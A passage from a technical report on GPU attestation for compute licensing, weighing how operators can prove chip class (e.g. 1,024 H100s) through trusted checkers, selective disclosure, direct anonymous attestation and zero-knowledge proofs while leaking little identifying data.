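The mode can't stop someone from measuring the current in a cable outside the chip. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but usually not its size or timing, so a network observer might still see when the GPUs exchange data. Kimpson reports no recordings made with the mode on, but the signal would probably look similar because the GPU still does the same arithmetic. Slower transfers could, however, change the pauses between steps.

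The equipment can be simple. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's own power readings with those of a household smart plug. During ordinary work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each watt the GPU reported. Hiding the GPU's telemetry would therefore do little to conceal its power draw from someone who controls the power supply.

### Inventory of leaks

The second column of the table refers to a claim about class alone, such as the claim that the 1,024 chips are H100s.

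| Item | Needed for the class claim? | What it exposes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | Yes | The die | Strong: Nvidia defines the field and Intel publishes an example |
| Nonce | Yes, to prevent replay | Which chips one request covered | Strong: visible in Intel's sample |
| Device identifier | Only to confirm that the chips are different | A chip's movements and the minimum size of the fleet | Strong: follows from counting and matching identifiers |
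| Driver and VBIOS versions | By the verifier, to find reference measurements | Maintenance habits and separately managed clusters | Moderate: the versions are exact, but the conclusions are guesses |
| Links between GPUs and switches | No | Possibly which chips share a server | Weak: Nvidia doesn't explain the values |
| Virtual machine measurements | No | Repeated use of the same software image | Moderate: follows from how hashes work |
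| Time of request | Only to show that the check fell within the agreed period | Job starts, restarts and failures | Moderate: depends on when the operator attests |
| Timing map of the chip | Only if the verifier uses it to test class | Possibly the identity of the chip | Weak: too few chips tested |
| Memory in use | Only to rule out a chip with less memory | An upper limit on the model's size | Moderate: software may reserve more than it uses |
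| Telemetry once a second | No | Whether a GPU is training | Strong for undisguised work: tested on nine GPU models |
| Hourly power averages | Only to rule out a chip with a lower power limit | Busy and idle hours | Strong for activity, weak for the amount of computing |
| Building power, twice a second or faster | No | Large training jobs and the length of each step | Moderate: simulation only |
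| One GPU's current, thousands of readings a second | No | Training, prefill and decode, to within seconds | Moderate: measured on single H200 NVLs |
| Performance counters | No | Types of inference work and traffic between GPUs | Strong with the mode off; Nvidia disables them when it is on |

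## Passing on only the class through a trusted checker

The simplest way to disclose less is for a trusted verifier, the checker, to read the full attestation report and pass on only one signed line, such as "GB100 family, genuine, checked this week". The relying party learns the chip's class without receiving its identifier, its firmware versions or the exact time of the check.

### From the full token to one line

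The checker has to write a new token and sign it with its own key, because an operator can't produce this line by deleting parts of Nvidia's token. Nvidia returns an overall token for each request and a separate token for each device. Only the device token gives the class, but it also contains the chip's identifier, and removing the identifier would invalidate the token.

For the job on 1,024 H100s, the check would have six steps:

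1. The relying party sends the checker a nonce.
2. The operator's servers pass the nonce to the chips and send their signed reports to the checker.
3. The checker verifies the certificates, signature, nonce and measurements for each chip.
4. It confirms that every chip is a GH100 and that all 1,024 identifiers are different.
5. It signs a reduced token and sends it to the relying party.
6. It deletes the reports.

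The relying party can't do the fourth step itself without the identifiers, so the checker has to count the chips and include the total in the reduced token.

The table sets Intel's sample token, which covers two Blackwell GPUs, beside a reduced version.

| | Full token | Reduced token |
|---|---|---|
| Class | `hwmodel`: GB100 | GB100 family |
| Number of chips | A block of 30 fields for each chip | 2 different chips |
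| Whether they are genuine | Separate results for signatures, certificates, measurements, secure boot and debugging | Yes |
| Chip identifiers | Two 48-digit numbers | None |
| Firmware | Driver 590.48.01, VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35 | None |
| Nonce | dfd20f0d... | The relying party's nonce |
| Time | Usually to the second | Week of 5 October 2026 |
| Who vouches for it | Nvidia, then Intel | The checker |

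For the 1,024-chip job, the reduced token would list 1,024 different chips of the GH100 family.

The parties have to agree in advance what "genuine" covers. If it includes the firmware measurements, an honest operator whose chips have repaired memory could fail the check. A second yes-or-no field for firmware would solve this but also show the relying party that at least one chip had a firmware problem.

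### Who could be the checker

Nvidia's remote service already does most of what the trusted checker would have to do, but it would also see everything the operator wants to hide from the relying party. According to its privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity and certificates. It promises to delete this data once it is no longer needed for the service, security or troubleshooting, but sets no fixed period. Nvidia says the service runs in an attested enclave, which helps protect the checks from tampering but evidently doesn't keep the identifiers from Nvidia.

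Access keys can link requests to a customer's account, but they are hard to do without because Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 it would slow down requests that lacked one. According to Nvidia's *Deployment Guide*, registered customers can get analytics on their own usage, so the company presumably keeps usage records for each account.

The operator could run the verifier instead. This discloses the least, because the operator already knows its own chips' identifiers, but the relying party would have to trust the operator's result. Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates its remote service lowest for local control and Trust Outpost, a verifier that customers run themselves, highest. Local control is an advantage for a customer protecting its own data, but under a licence the operator is the party that might cheat.

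An independent auditor would have less reason to lie, but it would learn the identifiers and times. If the operator pays the auditor, the relying party may also doubt its independence.

The remaining option is to run code in an enclave, a protected area of a server that the server's owner can't read or alter. Both sides inspect the code, build it and confirm that they get the same hash. The server's processor then signs a statement that code with this hash is running and that the code holds a particular key. The operator encrypts the chips' reports so that only this key can open them, and the code releases only the reduced token. The two sides might not have to write the code from scratch, because Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* lists a source code bundle among the files that approved customers can download.

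The enclave's location matters because someone with physical access to the server may be able to extract the enclave's keys. An operator with the keys could sign false lines, and a relying party with them could read the identifiers. A site that neither side controls would be safer.

| Checker | Who else learns the identifiers | Who else learns the times | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
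| Nvidia's remote service | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Verifier run by the operator | Nvidia, through revocation requests | Nvidia | The operator and Nvidia |
| Independent auditor | The auditor, and Nvidia through revocation requests | The auditor and Nvidia | The auditor and Nvidia |
| Inspected enclave | Nvidia, through revocation requests | The enclave's host and Nvidia | The processor's maker, the inspected code and Nvidia |

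### What a local verifier still sends to Nvidia

Nvidia appears in every row because even a verifier run outside the company needs Nvidia's reference measurements and revocation data. This applies to both the software described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* and Intel's optional local verifier.

A request for reference measurements contains a file name such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, according to the IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api*. Nvidia learns that someone at a certain internet address is interested in that die and driver version, but not which chip they are checking. All 1,024 chips can share the same files if their driver and VBIOS versions match.

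A verifier could hide even which files it needs by downloading and caching all of them, since Nvidia publishes a list of the file names. Nvidia's *RIM Store* describes software that reads the files from a local folder. Nvidia signs the files, so an operator that controlled the folder couldn't alter them unnoticed.

Revocation requests can show Nvidia which chip someone is checking and when. They use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a verifier asks about one certificate at a time. Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows a request that contains the certificate's serial number.

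A verifier can reuse a response for a limited time. The example response in Nvidia's documentation, which is for a reference-measurement certificate, is valid for 24 hours. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each response until its next update is due, or for a shorter time set by the user. If responses for device certificates also last a day, a verifier that checks a chip ten times in a day needs to ask Nvidia only once. But if the verifier sends its first request when a job starts, caching doesn't hide the start time from Nvidia.

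The verifier could hide from Nvidia when chips are working by refreshing the status of every chip, including idle ones, at the same time each night. Nvidia would still learn which chips the verifier covers, and so the minimum size of the fleet. Sending the status requests through an unrelated company's server would also hide the verifier's internet address.

Caching revocation responses conflicts with using a nonce to prevent their reuse. According to Socket's copy of the instructions for an Nvidia toolkit, local checks include a nonce in revocation requests by default. The nonce proves that Nvidia produced the response for that request, so a verifier that requires one can't accept an old response. Without the nonce, an operator that controls the cache could keep presenting a favourable response after Nvidia revoked the certificate, but only until the response expired.

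The operator could also collect the responses itself and attach them to its reports. AWS describes this method, called stapling, for web servers. Nvidia's signature would prevent the operator from forging a response, and the auditor wouldn't have to contact Nvidia about individual chips. Nvidia would still see the operator's requests.

A downloadable list of all revoked certificates would be better, because a verifier could search it without revealing which chip it was checking. Nvidia already provides an address for such a list covering certificates that sign a network card's reference measurements. If it did the same for GPU identity certificates, a local verifier could avoid sending Nvidia any chip's identity.

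Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost for sites with no outside connection because it caches both kinds of data. An auditor could also use Trust Outpost, but would first need an agreement with Nvidia. A treaty partner might not want its inspections to depend on Nvidia's permission.

### Opening only some fields of a signed token

A checker that writes a reduced token decides what the relying party will learn. With selective disclosure, the operator can make this choice later. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out the IETF's standard for doing this with tokens in JSON, a common text format that Nvidia's tokens also use.

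The checker, as issuer, puts a hash in place of each field the operator may want to hide. For the chip's class, it hashes a random value called a salt together with the field name `hwmodel` and the value GB100. It signs the token containing the hashes and gives the operator the token and the original items. To reveal the class, the operator sends the relying party the signed token and the class's salt, field name and value. The relying party hashes these three items together and confirms that the result is in the token.

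Without the salt, the relying party could hash every known driver version and look for a match among the hidden fields. The standard by Fett and colleagues recommends salts with 128 bits of randomness, which makes this search infeasible.

To support a claim about class, the operator would disclose the hardware model and the results showing that the chip is genuine, and withhold the identifier, firmware versions and connections to switches. The issuer's name and the expiry date must stay visible because the relying party needs them to judge whether the token is valid. The operator could use the same token to show a customer more fields than it shows a regulator.

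Even the number of hashes in a token can reveal something about the chip. If the checker added a field only when a measurement failed to match, an extra hash might indicate a chip with repaired memory. Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoy hashes in such cases.

The standard also lets the operator sign a fresh nonce each time it presents a token, so someone who has copied the token can't use it. This signature proves that the operator still holds the right key, but not that anyone has checked the chip recently. The operator could attach a new signature to a token based on a month-old report.

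A more serious privacy limitation is that the checker's signature and the hashes stay the same every time the operator shows the token. Two relying parties that compare records can tell they saw the same token, even if the operator opened different fields for each or none. Hiding the `ueid` therefore achieves little, because the signature can serve as another identifier.

Fett and colleagues suggest issuing a batch of tokens for the same facts and using each one once. Every token needs new salts and a new key for the operator's signature, and the checker should round or randomise the times in the token. Showing a separate token for each of the 1,024 chips every week for a year would take 53,248 tokens, compared with 52 if one token covered the whole group.

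Batches prevent relying parties from linking the tokens, but the checker can still recognise a token it issued if a relying party sends it back. Fett and colleagues say that no method based on salted hashes can prevent this. The IETF draft *SD-CWT* (2026) applies the same approach to CBOR, a compact binary format, and has the same weakness. An earlier IETF draft, *SPICE SD-CWT* (2024), acknowledged that CBOR tokens remain traceable even when they are issued in batches and each is used only once.

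### Checks that don't mark the start of a job

Attestation marks the start of a job when the job can't begin without it. For example, according to Nvidia's documentation for confidential containers, downloading an encrypted software image depends on attestation.

The operator can keep the class check separate from the workload by running it on a fixed schedule. For example, the checker could contact every enrolled chip at 02:00 each Sunday, whether or not the chip is busy. The time of the request then reveals nothing about the workload, and the reduced token gives the time only to the nearest week. A failure to answer still reveals that the chip is broken, disconnected or gone.

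A scheduled check may interrupt work, because if a job runs outside confidential-computing mode, the operator may have to pause it and reset the GPUs to obtain reports. The operator of a large training job might prefer to have each chip checked only once, at enrolment on installation. The checker would then learn each chip's identifier and installation date but nothing about later activity.

However, an older check is weaker evidence about the present. Since enrolment, the operator may have sold an H100, moved it or replaced it with a B200, and Nvidia may have revoked the H100's certificate. An enrolment check is enough if the relying party only wants to know what the operator installed. For a licence that covers a 14-day job, weekly checks would give two readings, and the operator could change the chips between them.

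Unpredictable checks make swapping chips riskier for the operator. Suppose it swaps its H100s for B200s for two days each week. If it knows when the checks take place, it can avoid them all. If there is one check at a random moment each week, each check has a 29% chance of falling during the swap, and four have a 74% chance of catching it at least once. These odds assume that the operator has to answer promptly and that the H100s can't answer from elsewhere during the swap. Random check times don't expose the job schedule as long as the checker chooses them without knowing the schedule.

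### Has the trust only moved?

The main objection to a checker is that someone still sees the full report and could leak the identifiers or certify false claims. These two risks need different remedies.

Requiring signatures from two independent checkers protects against false certification, because both would have to lie or make the same mistake. But if both see the full reports, either can leak them, which increases the operator's risk of exposure.

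Alternatively, the checkers could divide the information. The first would see the chips' reports but not the operator's name or the job. The second would know the operator and the job but see only the first checker's result. The second would hash the relying party's nonce with a secret random number and send the chips the hash, so that the first checker could not recognise the nonce. The first checker would then confirm that 1,024 different H100s had answered, and the second would issue the reduced token.

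This protects the operator only if the two checkers don't compare records and the first checker has no other way to identify the operator from the chips. Nvidia would be a poor choice for the first checker because its sales records might show who bought the chips.

Another way to address false certification would be for the checker to add every reduced token to a public log that it couldn't later edit, much as the organisations that issue website certificates already do. Anyone could then see if the checker had backdated a token or given two relying parties conflicting results. The checker would publish the tokens in weekly batches to avoid revealing when jobs start.

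A log entry doesn't prove the token is true. The checker could also log a salted hash of the full reports and leave the reports with the operator, which already knows what is in them. In a dispute, the operator could show them to a second auditor, who would compare them with the hash. This would expose many false tokens, but it couldn't reveal whether the checker had secretly copied the identifiers.

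A customer with a billing dispute can probably accept Nvidia or an auditor as the checker. Two rival states would have more reason to use an inspected enclave at a neutral site, use divided checkers, or seek a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal the chip's identity to any checker.

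## Proving the class without identifying the chip

A chip can prove that it belongs to a class while hiding, even from the verifier, which chip it is. In the early 2000s, cryptographers devised a way to do this for the security chips in personal computers, and manufacturers have since built it into millions of chips. As far as public documents show, no data-centre GPU supports it. An operator with existing Nvidia chips could instead keep the attestation report to itself and send the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that a valid report exists.

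### One key for a whole class

The simplest anonymous design gives every chip in a class the same private key. If Nvidia put the same private key in every GB100, any of these chips could sign the verifier's nonce, and the verifier would check the signature with the matching public key. The signature would not reveal which chip produced it.

In this design, anyone who extracted the shared key from one chip could sign for any number of chips that don't exist, and the verifier couldn't tell the false signatures from real ones. Faking the 1,024-chip cluster would take one stolen key instead of 1,024. If Nvidia revoked the key, every genuine GB100 would fail verification too.

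The risk also grows with the size of the class. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the shared key in a given year, a class of 100,000 chips would have about a 10% chance of leaking it that year. DVD players relied on similar shared secrets, and their copy protection failed after outsiders extracted the secrets.

The designers of trusted platform modules (TPMs) had to solve this problem. A TPM is a small security chip in a computer that holds keys and signs statements about the machine. In an early design, each TPM had its own key, and a third party that knew the chip's identity gave it a certificate under a new name. Like the trusted checker described earlier, this third party could identify the chip by comparing its records with the verifier's. In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen proposed direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which doesn't need a third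 party to keep the chip's identity secret.

### How direct anonymous attestation works

In DAA, each chip has its own secret number. An issuer, usually the manufacturer, gives the chip a credential for that number. The chip can then prove that it has a valid credential without showing the credential or the number. Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* describes a compact version, and the first device it suggests is a graphics chip.

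Their scheme uses mathematical groups in which it is easy to raise a value to a power but infeasible to work out the power from the result. It has five steps:

1. The issuer chooses a secret number γ and publishes w = g₂^γ, along with the fixed values g₁, g₂, h₁ and h₂.
2. The chip chooses a secret number f and a random number y′. It sends the issuer C = h₁^f · h₂^y′, which conceals f, and proves that it knows both numbers.
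3. The issuer chooses random numbers x and y″ and returns them with A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x+γ)). The chip adds y′ and y″ to get y. Its credential consists of A, x and y.
4. When a verifier sends a nonce, the chip disguises A as T = A · h₂^a, with a new random number a each time. It also picks a value B, called the base, and calculates K = B^f.
5. The chip sends B, K and T, with a proof that it knows a valid credential behind T and that the credential is for the same f as in K. The proof also covers the nonce, so nobody can reuse it.

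Before the third step, the issuer has to confirm that it is dealing with a genuine chip of the right class. After that, nobody can produce a valid A for a new secret without knowing γ. Anyone can still recognise a valid credential by using a pairing, a function e for which e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab). A valid credential satisfies this equation:

e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂)

The chip proves to the verifier that it holds values of A, x, y and f that satisfy the equation. It keeps the values secret because they would identify it.

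A small example shows how a chip can prove that it holds the number f in K = B^f without revealing f. Each power is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. If B is 2 and f is 7, then 2⁷ is 128 and K is 13. The chip picks a random number r, say 5, and calculates R = 2⁵, which becomes 9. It hashes R together with the nonce and the public values to get a challenge c, say 3. It then calculates s = r + c × f = 26, which it can shorten to 4 because the remainders repeat every 11 powers of 2.

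The chip sends c and s. The verifier divides B^s by K^c, which is 16 divided by 12 in this arithmetic, and gets 9, which is R. Hashing R with the same values gives 3 again, so the proof is valid. Because r is random and secret, s alone could have come from any f. A cheat who didn't know f would have to predict the hash before choosing R. In the real scheme the numbers are 256 bits long, so guessing is infeasible.

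At that size a signature takes 257 bytes, so signatures from all 1,024 chips would take about 263 kilobytes. An earlier version of the scheme needed 2,800 bytes per signature.

Anonymity depends on the second step, in which the chip generates f and the issuer never sees it. It would be simpler for the manufacturer to generate f and install it at the factory, but a manufacturer that kept a copy could trace the chip by calculating B^f for any signature and comparing the result with K. A treaty partner that doesn't trust Nvidia would therefore want the chip to generate f.

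The verifier learns only that the chip has a credential from a particular issuer key, so the issuer needs a separate key for each class. Nvidia could have one key for H100s and another for H200s, so that a verifier could distinguish the two products even though they share a die. But Nvidia could also secretly use a separate key for one customer's chips, and every signature from those chips would then identify the customer. Operators can guard against this by comparing the public keys their chips use.

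### Counting chips with a weekly label

If a chip uses a random base B for every signature, nobody can link two of its signatures. The signatures then can't prove the 1,024-chip claim, because a single H100 could answer 1,024 times. Theft is also as damaging as it is with a shared key, since a thief could use one stolen credential to impersonate a whole cluster.

DAA has an option that solves both problems. The chip calculates B by hashing an agreed label, called a basename. K is then a pseudonym that stays the same for a given chip and label. The table continues the small example, where the label gives a base of 2 in the first week and 3 in the second.

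| | Secret f | Pseudonym in week 1 | Pseudonym in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Chip 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 |

Two signatures from chip 1 in the first week both contain the pseudonym 13, so the verifier counts them as one chip. In the second week, both chips have new pseudonyms. With numbers of realistic size, the verifier can't match the new pseudonyms to the old ones if the standard decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds.

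Researchers have used the same property to limit abuse online. *Trollthrottle* (2020), a proposal to make fake comment campaigns more expensive, detects a reused label by comparing pseudonyms. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses labels to limit how much data one anonymous user can submit.

For the authorised job, the label might combine the relying party's name, the licence number and the week. The verifier would expect 1,024 different pseudonyms under that label. One stolen credential could add only one false chip to the count, so faking the whole cluster would again take 1,024 stolen credentials.

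The choice of label determines how much the verifier can infer. In the invented week of records described earlier, the verifier counted 1,344 chips and followed a failed server into another cluster. It could still do both if each chip kept one label for the whole week. If each chip got a new label for each job, the verifier would see the large job restart with eight new chips, but it couldn't recognise any of that job's chips in the other jobs.

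However, separate labels also make cheating possible. An operator with licences for two jobs at once could have the same 1,024 H100s answer for both while running one of the jobs on B200s. Two operators could share a set of chips in the same way. A common label would expose the double counting, but it would also reveal which chips the jobs or operators have in common. The parties could agree on a common label for a short period, such as an hour in which every licensed chip has to answer.

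The chip must also do the hashing itself. Suppose a verifier could choose the base directly and picked 2 one week and 8 the next. Since 8 is 2³, every pseudonym in the second week would be the cube of one from the first, and the verifier could match the two lists. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in the TPM 2.0 standard. An attacker could use its DAA commands to raise chosen values to the power of the chip's secret, which weakened the scheme's security.

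### Revoking a chip that has no name

Nvidia revokes an ordinary certificate by its serial number, but an anonymous signature doesn't have one. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) points out that even the manager of a DAA group can't see who signed. Brickell and Li's scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), extends DAA with a better way to deal with stolen keys, using two revocation lists.

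The private-key list contains the secrets of chips whose keys have become public. For every f on the list, the verifier calculates B^f and rejects the signature if the result equals K. This requires no extra work from the chip and one extra calculation per entry from the verifier. The check also works on old signatures, so a verifier can recheck past results when a stolen key is discovered. But anyone can then identify all of that chip's earlier signatures. Brickell and Li intend this as a penalty, although an honest operator would also suffer it if someone else had extracted the key.

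A thief may use a stolen key without publishing it. The signature list therefore contains the B and K values from suspicious signatures, and each chip has to prove that its own secret didn't produce any of them. Signing takes four of the scheme's main calculations, and each entry on the list adds three more for the chip and two for the verifier. With 100 entries, each chip would perform 304 calculations instead of four, and the verifier would perform an extra 204,800 to check a 1,024-chip cluster. Brickell and Li accept the extra work because they expect people to extract keys from hardware only rarely.

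A verifier can also use the signature list to track a chip. Suppose it wants to know whether a chip that answered in March is still in use in October. It adds the March signature to the list, and the chip that made that signature can no longer prove that it didn't. Brickell and Li's protection is that the owner can see the proof fail and so knows that someone has revoked the chip or is tracing it. In a cluster check, the verifier would already have its answer by then. The operator should therefore accept only a public list, the same for everyone, from a revocation manager that has to give evidence for each entry.

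The published EPID scheme leaves out the optional label, although Brickell and Li say they could easily restore it. Checking 1,024 different chips would need both the label and the revocation lists.

### What became of EPID

Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008. One use of EPID was attestation for SGX, Intel's enclave technology. Intel gave each processor a unique signing key that belonged to an EPID group, and ran an online service that checked the signatures.

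According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, the company closed that service on 2 April 2025, and its more recent products support only attestation with ECDSA, a common type of digital signature without built-in anonymity. Intel had already said in 2022 that its newest Xeon Scalable server processors no longer supported EPID, mainly because data-centre customers preferred ECDSA, which gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure.

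Those customers were probably checking machines they owned or rented, so hiding one machine among millions was of little use to them. An operator that has to satisfy a regulator or a rival state has more reason to want anonymity, but few operators are in that position yet, so chip makers may see little demand for it.

### Hiding an ordinary report inside a proof

Mobile phones have a similar problem. The European Union wants digital identity documents that nobody can link from one use to the next, but the security chips in most phones can produce only ordinary ECDSA signatures. Researchers have therefore developed zero-knowledge proofs about these signatures, and the same approach could work for a GPU. The chip would produce its usual report and the operator's server would produce the proof, so neither the report nor the chip's certificates would leave the operator's site.

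The verifier would supply the nonce, the class, Nvidia's root key, a list of accepted firmware measurements and a list of revoked certificates. The server would then prove that it has a report and certificates for which all of these statements are true:

1. Nvidia's certificates lead from the root key to a provisioner's key.
2. The provisioner's key signed a device identity certificate.
3. The device identity key signed a certificate for an attestation key.
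4. The attestation key signed the report.
5. The report contains the verifier's nonce.
6. The evidence gives the GPU model as GB100.
7. The measurements match an entry on the accepted list.
8. None of the certificates has expired or appears on the revocation list.

The verifier would learn that the statements are true, but not the chip's identifier, its keys, its firmware version or any of the signatures. The signatures have to stay hidden because each one is unique, so anyone who later saw the same report elsewhere could match its signature.

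The server doesn't have to hide certificates that many chips share. If every GB100 has the same model certificate and provisioner certificate, the verifier can check those openly, which leaves three signatures to prove in secret. But if Nvidia uses several provisioners, showing which one signed would narrow down which chip it is.

For the sixth statement, the proof has to show that "GB100" comes from the GPU model field and not from another part of the data where the operator could place the same characters. It must therefore follow the structure of the certificates and report from the beginning.

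The eighth depends on how Nvidia provides revocation information. If Nvidia published a signed, sorted list of revoked serial numbers, the server could prove that the hidden number falls between two neighbouring entries and so isn't on the list. Nvidia documents a method for checking GPU certificates one request at a time. With that method, the server could prove that Nvidia's signed answer was favourable while keeping the number hidden from the verifier, but Nvidia would still see the request.

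Weekly pseudonyms are harder to add to existing chips because each one has to be computed with a secret from inside the chip, and Nvidia's chips don't provide one for this purpose. If the server hashed only the label and the chip's identifier, Nvidia, or anyone else with a list of identifiers, could hash them all and look for matches. If the operator chose the secret, it could give one chip several secrets and therefore several pseudonyms. The alternative is a single proof that covers all 1,024 reports and adds a ninth statement, that their identifiers are all different. This proof would be much larger, with more than 3,000 hidden signatures.

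A variant that requires less computation starts from the token that Nvidia's remote service issues for each GPU. The server would prove that Nvidia signed a token in which `hwmodel` is GB100, while hiding the `ueid` and the signature. The proof involves only one hidden signature, and Nvidia has already checked the firmware and certificates. Unlike selective disclosure, this variant reveals no signature that could link one use to the next. Nvidia would still know which chip it had checked.

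### Proof sizes and times

*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, November 2024) describes a proof system for existing identity documents such as mobile driving licences. According to *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), the system's proofs are a few hundred kilobytes, and a modern smartphone can generate one in less than two seconds.

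Microsoft's Crescent does most of its computation in advance, preparing a proof once for each credential and then adapting it for each use. eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) compares it with Longfellow, the system based on Frigo and shelat's paper. On a workstation processor, Crescent's preparation took 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for a mobile driving licence, and 20 seconds and 593 megabytes for an identity token in a simpler format. These figures exclude the proof that ties the credential to its owner's device. In both systems, reading the credential's structure was the most demanding step for the party making the proof, so a GPU's long certificates could matter as much as its signatures.

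Crescent's approach would suit only part of the GPU problem. A device identity certificate stays the same for the life of the chip, so the server could prepare that part of the proof once. But the report is new every time because it contains the nonce, so the server would have to prove that part again for each request.

Crescent also uses a proof system called Groth16, whose set-up requires secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Two rival states could generate them jointly, and the procedure stays secure if either side destroys its share. Frigo and shelat's system needs no secret set-up.

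None of these figures applies directly to Nvidia's chips. The phone systems mainly use an elliptic curve called P-256 and the SHA-256 hash, while Nvidia's verification software for Hopper requires signatures on the larger P-384 curve and SHA-384 hashes. The numbers in P-384 are 1.5 times as long, so checking a signature takes about 1.5 times as many steps. Each step may take up to 2.25 times as much computation, so the whole check may take up to 3.4 times as much. SHA-384 takes about a quarter more computation than SHA-256 for the same amount of data.

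A driving licence proof involves two signatures, the issuer's and the phone's, while a GPU proof would involve three if the upper certificates are public. Scaling up the two-second figure gives about ten seconds per GPU on phone-class hardware. If the 128 servers in the 1,024-chip cluster worked in parallel, each handling its own eight GPUs one after another, the whole cluster would take about 80 seconds. The proofs would take up about 300 megabytes at 300 kilobytes each, or more if proof size also grows with the curve. These are rough estimates for a system nobody has built, but they suggest that a daily or weekly check would be practical.

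Other work is moving towards X.509, the certificate format Nvidia uses. *zk-X509* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs over existing X.509 certificates, so that people can prove facts about their identity on a blockchain. Its methods might work for a GPU's certificates, but the proof would also have to cover the attestation report, which has a different format.

### How large a crowd the chip hides in

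Even a perfect proof reveals that the answer came from some chip in the class. The chip's anonymity depends on how many chips could have produced the proof (the anonymity set). If all N of them are equally likely, an observer lacks log₂ N bits of the information needed to identify the chip. The table starts with a hypothetical class of 100,000 chips.

| What the observer knows | Chips left | Bits unknown |
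|---|---|---|
| Only the class | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Also a driver version found on 2% of them | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Also a network address that narrows those to a tenth | 200 | 7.6 |
| Instead, that the chip belongs to a customer with eight | 8 | 3 |
| Instead, a firmware version found on only one chip | 1 | 0 |

If only eight chips could be the one in use, a random guess is right one time in eight. An observer who knows the customer has gained 13.6 bits of information about the chip's identity without attacking the cryptography.

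In the 1,024-chip case, the relying party granted the licence, so it already knows who the operator is. The anonymity set is therefore the operator's own fleet, not every GB100 or H100 in the world. An operator with 50,000 H100s can change which ones it uses from job to job without anyone noticing. An operator with exactly 1,024 has no choice of chips to hide, because every chip has to respond every time.

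Details sent with a proof can narrow down which chip produced it. DAA hides which chip signed a message but not what the message contains, so if a chip signs its full list of firmware measurements, an unusual one may identify it. The zero-knowledge approach avoids this if the server proves only that the measurements are on the accepted list. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* notes that an exact expiry date can also act as a unique identifier, and that Crescent can prove a credential hasn't expired without showing the date.

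Identifying information in network traffic is harder to hide. If each server sends its own proof, the verifier can group the proofs by internet address and recognise the same server the following week. The operator should collect all the proofs at one address, shuffle them and send them together at a fixed time.

### What today's GPUs support

No data-centre GPU maker appears to offer DAA, EPID or any other anonymous attestation today. Nvidia's documented attestation procedure for Hopper and Blackwell relies on a certificate unique to each chip. Some GPU servers have a TPM that supports DAA, but a TPM can attest only to the server, not to the GPUs plugged into it.

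Nvidia might be able to add DAA without redesigning its chips. An H100 already derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses, and new firmware could derive f similarly. Nvidia would then check an ordinary report once and issue the anonymous credential. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2021), an IETF draft, proposes fitting DAA into remote attestation by adding a DAA issuer to the roles of attester, verifier and relying party.

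Nvidia would have to choose the scheme carefully, because errors in DAA have gone unnoticed for years. Smyth, Ryan and Chen found a flaw in the original 2004 version that let an eavesdropper break its privacy, and published a repair (*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*). Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann found mistakes in the security proofs of several later schemes that rely on the same type of assumption as EPID (*Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, 2016). A scheme with a faulty proof may still be secure, but any flaw would be very hard to correct once the scheme was built into silicon.

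An operator could build the zero-knowledge version without waiting for new firmware, since it uses reports that H100s and B200s can already produce. The operator would still need a verifier willing to accept a proof system that nobody has tested on GPU reports.

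## Tying the claim to a workload and a whole cluster

A genuine report from an H100 contains nothing about the work the chip is doing, so reports from all 1,024 H100s don't rule out that B200s ran the job. The verifier also needs evidence that links the chips to the job, and it has to account for any chips that produced no report.

### What the GPU's report leaves out

A user of Nvidia's developer forum asks, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether attestation can identify the process, container or model running on a GPU at a given time. The procedure described earlier can't, because it measures the chip's firmware and settings, which stay the same whichever program runs. IETF's *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation* (2025), a draft format for reports from GPUs and other devices, likewise covers only the device's identity and the state of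 its firmware and configuration.

The server's main processor can help tie the claim about the chip to a workload, because it runs the program that sends work to the GPU. Intel says that a GPU needs a confidential virtual machine to form a complete protected environment. The two exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel. With Intel's TDX technology, the server can produce a signed report that includes hashes of the virtual machine's initial contents and of software it loads as it starts.

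The processor's report also has a 64-byte field called report data, which software inside the virtual machine fills in. This field can hold a nonce, a public key or a hash, so it can also hold a reference to a job.

### Binding a job to one server

The operator first writes a job file that contains the licence number and hashes of the job's code and starting data. It then calculates a commitment:

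c = hash(salt, job file)

The secret salt prevents anyone from identifying the job file by guessing. The operator gives c to the relying party when it receives the licence, and can't substitute another job later.

Existing components could then support a check with seven steps on each eight-GPU server:

1. The relying party sends a nonce.
2. A launcher, which is a small program in the confidential virtual machine, hashes the job's code and data and confirms that they match the job file.
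3. The launcher creates a pair of session keys for this run and calculates d = hash(nonce, c, public session key).
4. The server produces a signed report on the virtual machine with d in the report data field.
5. The eight GPUs sign their own reports, with d as the nonce.
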